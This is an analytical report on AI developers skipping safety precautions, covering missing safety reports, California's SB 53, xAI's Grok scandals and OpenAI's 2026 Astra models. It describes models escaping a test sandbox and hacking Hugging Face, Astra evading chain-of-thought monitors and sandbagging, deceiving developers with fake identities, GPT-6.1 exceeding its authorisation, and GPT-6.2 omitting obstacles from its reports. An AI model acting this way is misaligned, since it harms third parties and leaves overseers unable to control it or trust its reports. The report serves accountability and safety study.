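### Not testing, testing briefly and not publishing

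These cases have different consequences. A company that doesn't test a model doesn't know what it is selling, and one that tests too briefly may mistakenly believe that it does. A company that tests properly and keeps the results to itself may have a safe product, but nobody outside the company can confirm that.

| Case | What the public evidence supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and other OpenAI models, spring 2025 | Testing too briefly, and for one kind of biology test apparently not testing | Whether the tests missed anything |
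| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not publishing on time | Which tests Google ran, and for how long |
| GPT-4.1 | Not publishing a system card | How much testing OpenAI did |
| GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro | Not publishing results for the Pro versions | Whether OpenAI tested them separately |

Missing safety reports are the best-documented failure because anyone can see that a report isn't on a company's website. Outsiders learn about skipped or hurried tests only when someone inside the company talks, so the public cases may be nearly all of them or only a small fraction.

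Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies that couldn't keep even their basic promises on safety reports were clearly releasing models too quickly. He may be right, but a missing report is weak evidence of haste, because Google could have tested Gemini for months and then been slow to publish the report. The eight testers' accounts are much better evidence, even though the testers are anonymous.

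To explain the missing reports, the companies said that the report was on its way, the model wasn't advanced enough to need one, or the model was really an older one. Nobody claimed that a report would be pointless because the tests couldn't prove the model safe.

### The AI Safety Index

Individual cases can't show how common these failures are. The broadest attempt to compare companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Up to June 3, 2026, the institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire it sent them. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

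The highest grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index was a C+, which went to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while the French company Mistral, the Chinese company DeepSeek and xAI all failed. The top three were closer than their letter grades make them look. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the averages as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale, so OpenAI missed one by 0.02 points.

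The Future of Life Institute gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, which includes testing, and four of the nine companies got an F. For information sharing, the best grade was a B+ and nobody failed. For safety frameworks, the grades ran from B- down to F. The reviewers thought companies were better at sharing information than at assessing risks, which is a little surprising after a year of headlines about missing reports.

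That comparison requires caution because each reviewer chose how much weight to give the indicators, and a B in one area may not mean the same as a B in another. The individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Some of the evidence comes from the companies' own answers. The reviewers also aren't neutral on every point. One is the president of Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of not following its own safety plan.

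The Index also doesn't count how many models came out with a full set of tests or a report on time, and eWeek points out that the scores don't certify the safety of any particular model. The Index is probably sound as a judgement by informed people about each company's general practice. A careful launch-by-launch count would be better evidence of compliance, and it wouldn't be hard to make, at least for the reports.

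The reviewers found that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can block a launch. They recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

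### From promises to legal duties

That voluntary system consists mainly of three sets of promises. Under the 2023 White House pledge, a company's report should include its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing. That October, Google and other companies accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, under which they should publicly report what a system can do and where people shouldn't use it.

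At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they evaluate safety and to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in assessing risk. They could withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but they were still supposed to share it with their home governments. Google's silence about outside evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like a breach of these commitments. Google faced no consequences because the commitments have no penalties.

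According to City AM, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required companies to tell the public what their models can do. That was true in the United States in April 2025, but California now has such a law. Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that the European Union's threshold is 10^25.

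The California law makes two of the ordinary precautions at least partly mandatory. Large developers must publish a safety report summarizing how they assessed catastrophic risks and what outside evaluators did. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists further duties, including protecting whistleblowers and regularly sending the state summaries of the risks from models used internally.

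The state mostly lets companies set their own rules on testing, staged release and the power to block a launch, but they must publish a safety framework and follow it. A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework, but probably not if it never promised the test or amended the framework first. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, has summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

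One argument for making companies disclose their practices is that it gives lawmakers evidence for better rules later. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma lawmakers face, in which early rules may lock in bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. Disclosure helps only if somebody checks what companies report. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. California created an official framework for AI auditing in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

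New York enacted its own law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in late 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three state laws as rules about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests they could become a national standard in practice, though the federal government may try to override some of them.

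The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing by requiring companies to evaluate their most powerful models for risks, whether or not they have promised to. Companies can sign the accompanying Code of Practice, which is voluntary, to show that they comply with the Act.

Most of the cases above came before these American laws took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro three weeks before California's law took effect. It released GPT-5.4 Pro afterward, but whether that model needed its own report probably depends on whether it counts as a separate model, so OpenAI's "same model" argument now has legal consequences.

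### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and rated it High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

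Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law and called the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no sign of this in GPT-5.3-Codex. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on substitute tests.

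Of these cases, this one comes closest to being excused by the difficulty of the science. OpenAI couldn't measure the property that mattered, and it launched without the safeguards. It later took the opposite approach to Astra's hacking skills, assuming the worst because it couldn't rule it out. So an uncertain measurement doesn't force a company to go ahead without safeguards. OpenAI could also have clarified the ambiguous sentence before the launch with almost no effort.

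The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. No penalty under SB 53 seems to have become public since. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company that City AM valued at $300 billion in 2025. An official finding that OpenAI had broken its word would therefore probably hurt it more than the fine.

In July 2026 a much bigger case exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state official told lawmakers in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's. Lawmakers presumably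 didn't want to discourage companies from testing rigorously. But OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure their abilities accurately, so the law exempted them when they were most dangerous. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on November 16. According to news reports, he sued under older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and of misleading the public about it. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits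 from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If OpenAI has to hand over internal documents in the case, they may show more about why it skipped precautions than any of its public statements have.

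## xAI's Grok: few precautions at a company that warns of AI danger

Elon Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014 and has campaigned for stricter regulation of it, yet his own AI company, xAI, has repeatedly skipped simple precautions. Musk has also said he has partly made his peace with AI turning out badly. xAI is therefore a natural place to check whether companies ever skip safety work because they feel it is futile.

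xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with its own website and app. Grok also has an account on X, Musk's social network, where any user can mention it under somebody else's post and get an answer in public. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence.

### Sixteen hours in July 2025

On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's account on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that the change accidentally brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025), suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread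 hate online.

The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the account. X deleted some of the posts within hours. That Tuesday, xAI said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). On Saturday it apologised, said it had removed the old code, and published Grok's new system prompt.

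xAI released the change without testing it or rolling it out gradually. As OpenAI could have done with GPT-4o, xAI could have compared the old and new versions, using a few hundred posts from X, including some by users trying to bait the chatbot. Grok was praising Hitler in public within hours, so such a test would probably have caught the problem. A filter on Grok's posts would also have helped, and xAI evidently could build one, because it said it had done so within a day.

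The danger was not new, either. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users took less than a day to bait it into praising Hitler. In May 2025, Grok itself had denied the Holocaust and kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The MechaHitler incident was therefore the second time in two months that a change to Grok's instructions had reached the public before anyone at the company stopped it.

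Musk offered another explanation on July 12, when he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt hadn't fixed Grok's politics and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative quotes him. He meant that instructions couldn't fully override what the model had learned in training. This is a real alignment problem, and it may explain why the old instructions had such an extreme effect. But if a model is that hard to steer, a company has more reason to test each change to the instructions.

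### Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 in a livestream late on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts. The presenters talked for almost an hour without mentioning them, according to Engadget. Musk called Grok 4 the smartest AI in the world, and xAI began selling a $300-a-month subscription to its most powerful version.

xAI published no system card for Grok 4, although it had promised in Seoul the year before to be open about its risk assessments. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company didn't answer when asked whether a card existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and said it broke with the practice of other major labs. He wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks worked for a competitor, but outsiders had no way to answer his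 questions.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. If he was right, xAI, like Google with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had results it could have published.

Users soon found two problems that Grok 4's testers had either missed or tolerated. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. When asked for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's first, including on Israel and Palestine. xAI explained both problems within days and changed the system prompt to reduce them. The second is arguably a small failure of alignment, since xAI presumably didn't want its chatbot to consult Musk's views. A tester could have found both problems by asking Grok ordinary questions.

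In August 2025, about six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a model card for it and a risk management framework. The framework focuses on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so it mostly didn't apply to what went wrong next.

### Undressing people on request

xAI introduced a "Spicy" mode for sexual content in August 2025, as TechSpot reports. On December 29, according to Newswav, X presented its users with a feature for altering real photos. Users could ask Grok to put the woman in somebody's picture into a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

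Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

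Three other counts are public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined a sample for the research group AI Forensics. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for a day, as Bloomberg reported in *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Finding |
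|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in all |
| CCDH | Dec 29 to Jan 8 | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million in all; 101 showed children, or about 23,000 in all |
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 30 of these showed girls or young women who looked 18 or under |
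| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day of Grok's posts | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |

The estimates are fairly close. Oh's rate is about 160,000 images a day, and the New York Times estimate averages 200,000. CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children. It also includes anyone in swimwear or underwear, so some of the 3 million were probably pictures users requested of themselves.

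The estimate for children is much less certain. The sample included only 101 such images, so chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. At the rate AI Forensics found, the same 4.6 million images would include only about 7,000 of girls and young women in minimal clothing, though most of AI Forensics' sample came from before the surge. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). The studies mostly weren't counting nudity, so his statement neither contradicts their findings nor addresses them.

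X limited the feature to paying users on January 8, eight days after Musk's post, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said nobody could use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothes. The limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website. In June 2026, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

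xAI could have discovered the problem before launch by uploading a photo of a clothed person and asking Grok to undress them. It could also have offered the feature to a few thousand users first. The company may not have had many people to run such a trial. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that reportedly put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

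Grok's permissiveness seems to have been at least partly deliberate. Virginia's attorney general, who has sued the company, says most major developers design their products so that they can't make sexualised images. He says Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" or "girl" didn't necessarily mean someone was underage. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, also reports the company's reply that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place in Grok, and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. But many of these users got images of people in bikinis just by asking for them.

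### Investigations without penalties so far

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and authorities in several other countries opened investigations. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on January 12, 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in October, with no finding. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

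The European Commission hadn't reached a decision by December 3, 2026. Under European law, X must assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. The Commission did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but Cook and Chan (2026) explain in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the fine was over X's blue checkmarks.

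In France, investigating judges took over a criminal inquiry in May 2026 after Musk failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The inquiry covers suspected complicity in distributing child pornography as well as sexual deepfakes. Musk has called its original accusations politically motivated. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Both states rely heavily on press reports, and no court has ruled on their claims.

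None of these authorities had announced a penalty over the images by early December, eleven months after the surge. SpaceX evidently expects to pay something, though. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it disclosed a reserve of more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, according to the OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026).

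### Musk's resignation as an explanation

At the Grok 4 launch, Musk admitted that creating an intelligence far greater than our own was somewhat unnerving. "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" he asked (Fortune, 2025). He thought it would most likely be good, but said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

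Quoting only the second half of Musk's remark makes him sound more fatalistic than he was. He was optimistic, though somewhat resigned, and he said nothing about whether testing works. Still, a chief executive who has accepted that things may end badly might put less effort into preventing it, and his staff might do the same.

The pattern of precautions at xAI doesn't fit that explanation well. Someone who thinks catastrophe is beyond anyone's control should lose interest first in tests for catastrophic dangers, but Hendrycks said xAI had run those tests. The company neglected more mundane checks, such as whether its chatbot would praise Hitler or undress a stranger in an image. Those checks are useful whatever one believes about the fate of humanity. xAI also doesn't seem to have given hopelessness as a reason for any of the three failures.

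The belief that someone else would do it anyway doesn't excuse the image tool either. Other "nudifying" tools already existed, but their reach was far smaller than Grok's. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak. Even a crude restriction made a difference, since far fewer images appeared when X put the feature behind a paywall.

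Commercial motives are a better explanation. xAI was racing OpenAI and had marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" that others rejected. On January 6, in the middle of the surge, X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Musk's taste probably mattered too. In March 2026, with investigations under way, he said that Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, would permit whatever is "allowed in an R-rated movie", according to PC Gamer. His remark at the launch doesn't seem to have caused these decisions, although internal documents could show otherwise.

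### The case questions

| Question | Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Grok 4, July 2025 | Image tool, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which precaution was missing? | A test of the change, and a gradual rollout | A safety report at launch | Adequate safeguards against undressing real people, and a staged release |
| Was it available? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What would it have cost? | Probably hours | Probably days of writing, if the tests were done | Probably days or weeks, and some users |
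| Who decided? | Not public | Not public | Not public, though Musk promoted the tool |
| What reason did they give? | Afterwards, a coding mistake | None | Afterwards, misuse by "bad actors" |
| Was unsolved alignment the obstacle? | No, though it may have made the posts worse | No | No |

Very little of this harm depended on alignment being unsolved. The difficulty of alignment mattered most in the antisemitic posts, if Musk was right that Grok's training kept overriding its instructions. It also makes determined users harder to stop when they trade prompts for getting around Grok's limits, and xAI may never be able to block them all. But in the image scandal, Grok mostly did what users asked and what its instructions apparently allowed, so a perfectly obedient model with the same instructions would have produced the same pictures.

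## OpenAI's Astra models: pausing, releasing and holding back in 2026

OpenAI competes in the same market as xAI, yet in the second half of 2026 it paused training, delayed one Astra model and cancelled the launch of another. Astra is its most capable line. These decisions followed a security incident that OpenAI had caused, so it is hard to say how much of the caution was voluntary.

### The July incident and the August pauses

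In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI began treating the break-in as a security incident on July 5 and later called it a "warning shot". The outside groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

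OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident. It had concluded this only the night before. The company paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI was the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

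On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, but on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to safer systems. The company gave priority to safety and alignment research. It didn't say how much the delays cost. It estimated the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20%, which means that every 100 chips running monitored work need about 20 more to check it. A company with a fixed number of chips can therefore do about a sixth less of that work.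 That is a large reduction, but the computing needed for monitoring grows with the amount of work, so a smaller developer would lose about the same proportion.

### What "Critical" means

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

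Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke through the defences of both. By September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model met the threshold.

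The label affected training as well as release, because OpenAI requires safeguards during a Critical model's development, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm arising in two ways. The first is that a criminal uses the model to attack somebody. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the model into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model, which is why OpenAI has separate filters behind it. If those filters independently caught nine out of ten of the remaining requests, fewer than 1% of all attempts would succeed. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they look for wording that gets past both the model and the filters.

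The second route is for the model to attack somebody on its own initiative, as happened in July. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems, to see whether a model would attack those instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that can automatically stop a suspicious action in a customer's session.

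These are large improvements, but no published number defines "sufficiently", and OpenAI judged its own product. The second result also comes from a test modelled on an incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks trying not to repeat. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, later made the general point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix it. He said developers therefore need evidence that the improvement holds outside those tests.

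### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after it first said it couldn't rule out Critical ability. Vetted organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking skills. OpenAI warned everyone else that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

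OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on the same day, with sections on outside tests by Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). This was a clear improvement on 2025 and early 2026, when reports were missing.

OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring, which relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which testers had told the model to hide. Even so, monitoring was supposed to be the backup in case alignment failed,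 and it had become less reliable as the model became more dangerous.

The evidence on alignment was mixed too. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date", and in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, the model got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real life. Robert Kirk of AISI still found the results concerning, because Astra also attacked targets it had described as real.

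OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so both results may be right. A model can get better at respecting the limits its developer tests while getting worse in situations the developer hasn't thought of, which is a good reason to let outsiders run their own tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 16, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report such problems internally. Four days later, an AI agent in training got limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the activity didn't stop until two and a half hours after that. If this was a highest-priority alert, staff missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing the activity by about two hours.

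OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it looked for the cause. During this second pause, on Monday, September 28, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was that GPT-6.1 had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models, and more likely to exceed its authorisation to finish a task. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), it had also become more persistent, which is normally a selling point. The two failings are worse together than either is alone. If somebody asks an agent to free up space on a company's server, a persistent agent that ignores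 its limits might delete another team's files and, if it is also deceptive, report only that it had freed up the space.

The public statements don't say who made the decision. The Safety Advisory Group can only advise OpenAI's leaders, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to an OpenAI (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Jain spoke for the decision, but she may not have had the power to enforce it against the chief executive. Everyone with the formal power to block GPT-6.1 worked for OpenAI or sat on its board.

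The decision probably hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers, and Jackson describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. On the same day, OpenAI argued that AI developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run with reinforcement learning, a standard it hadn't met itself in the summer.

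### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said it would keep GPT-6.1's base model and work on the failings in later versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1.

One outside test before that launch shows what a few weeks of access can achieve. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got the model on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing one version with the outer filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse dangerous requests. Unlike earlier models, it rarely refused to help someone evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every time. Customers would probably have been safe anyway, because the version with all its safeguards refused throughout, but SecureBio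 had found in less than a week that one layer of protection was missing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, argued that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground on alignment, since he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

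Leaving out known obstacles looks like a mild form of the dishonesty that helped lead OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1's launch. OpenAI may have had good reasons for releasing GPT-6.2 and not GPT-6.1, but it gave no scores for GPT-6.1 in its statements on the cancellation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard easily, barely met it, or was held to a lower one.

### The rules of November 18

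The day after the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its rules for models from training to public release. A model moves from research to internal use and then to external release. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the model's safety and its safeguards. It may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The rules are strictest for research, where models haven't finished their safety training and can take huge numbers of actions that no person checks. OpenAI writes that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from these models. It therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they do and has teams of its own strongest models try to break out. The company treats unsolved alignment here as a reason to take more precautions, contrary to the argument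 from futility.

Staff can also stop research models centrally. The models stop producing output within 35 seconds of the order, even if the researchers did not build a stop function into their own programs. They also stop if the central control system fails. This is good engineering, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If the delay on September 20 came mostly from people deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

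The next stage is internal use, which OpenAI describes as a big change in risk because a model on employees' computers can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Before this stage, models must pass tests of alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor them. One kind of test replays records of real coding work to show how the new model would have behaved. For external release, OpenAI promises further evaluations and a system card, plus outside testing of its most capable models. After release, it looks for misuse across many accounts, which can expose an attacker who splits a job among several.

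When a safeguard fails, OpenAI investigates even if nobody was harmed. Any employee can propose making an incident public, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff. That should make incidents harder to hide. But OpenAI promises disclosure only where it is possible and appropriate, and the group is made up of the company's own leaders. Jackson points to a recent failure in which OpenAI seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents got into Australian government medical data.

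### Whether OpenAI chose caution or was pushed into it

On a favourable reading, a company under heavy competition can take ordinary precautions. OpenAI held up Astra for about four weeks, stopped some of its most valuable training twice, accepted a large computing bill and gave up a launch, yet it still released two flagship models in eleven weeks. Its main rival was also being careful, which probably made caution easier. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and giving models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping.

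On the other reading, OpenAI adopted the precautions only because its lack of them had been exposed. Before July, it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every test or training run in which a model used tools. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Switching off refusals made sense for measuring the models' full abilities, but a monitor that only watches for a break-out needn't affect the score.

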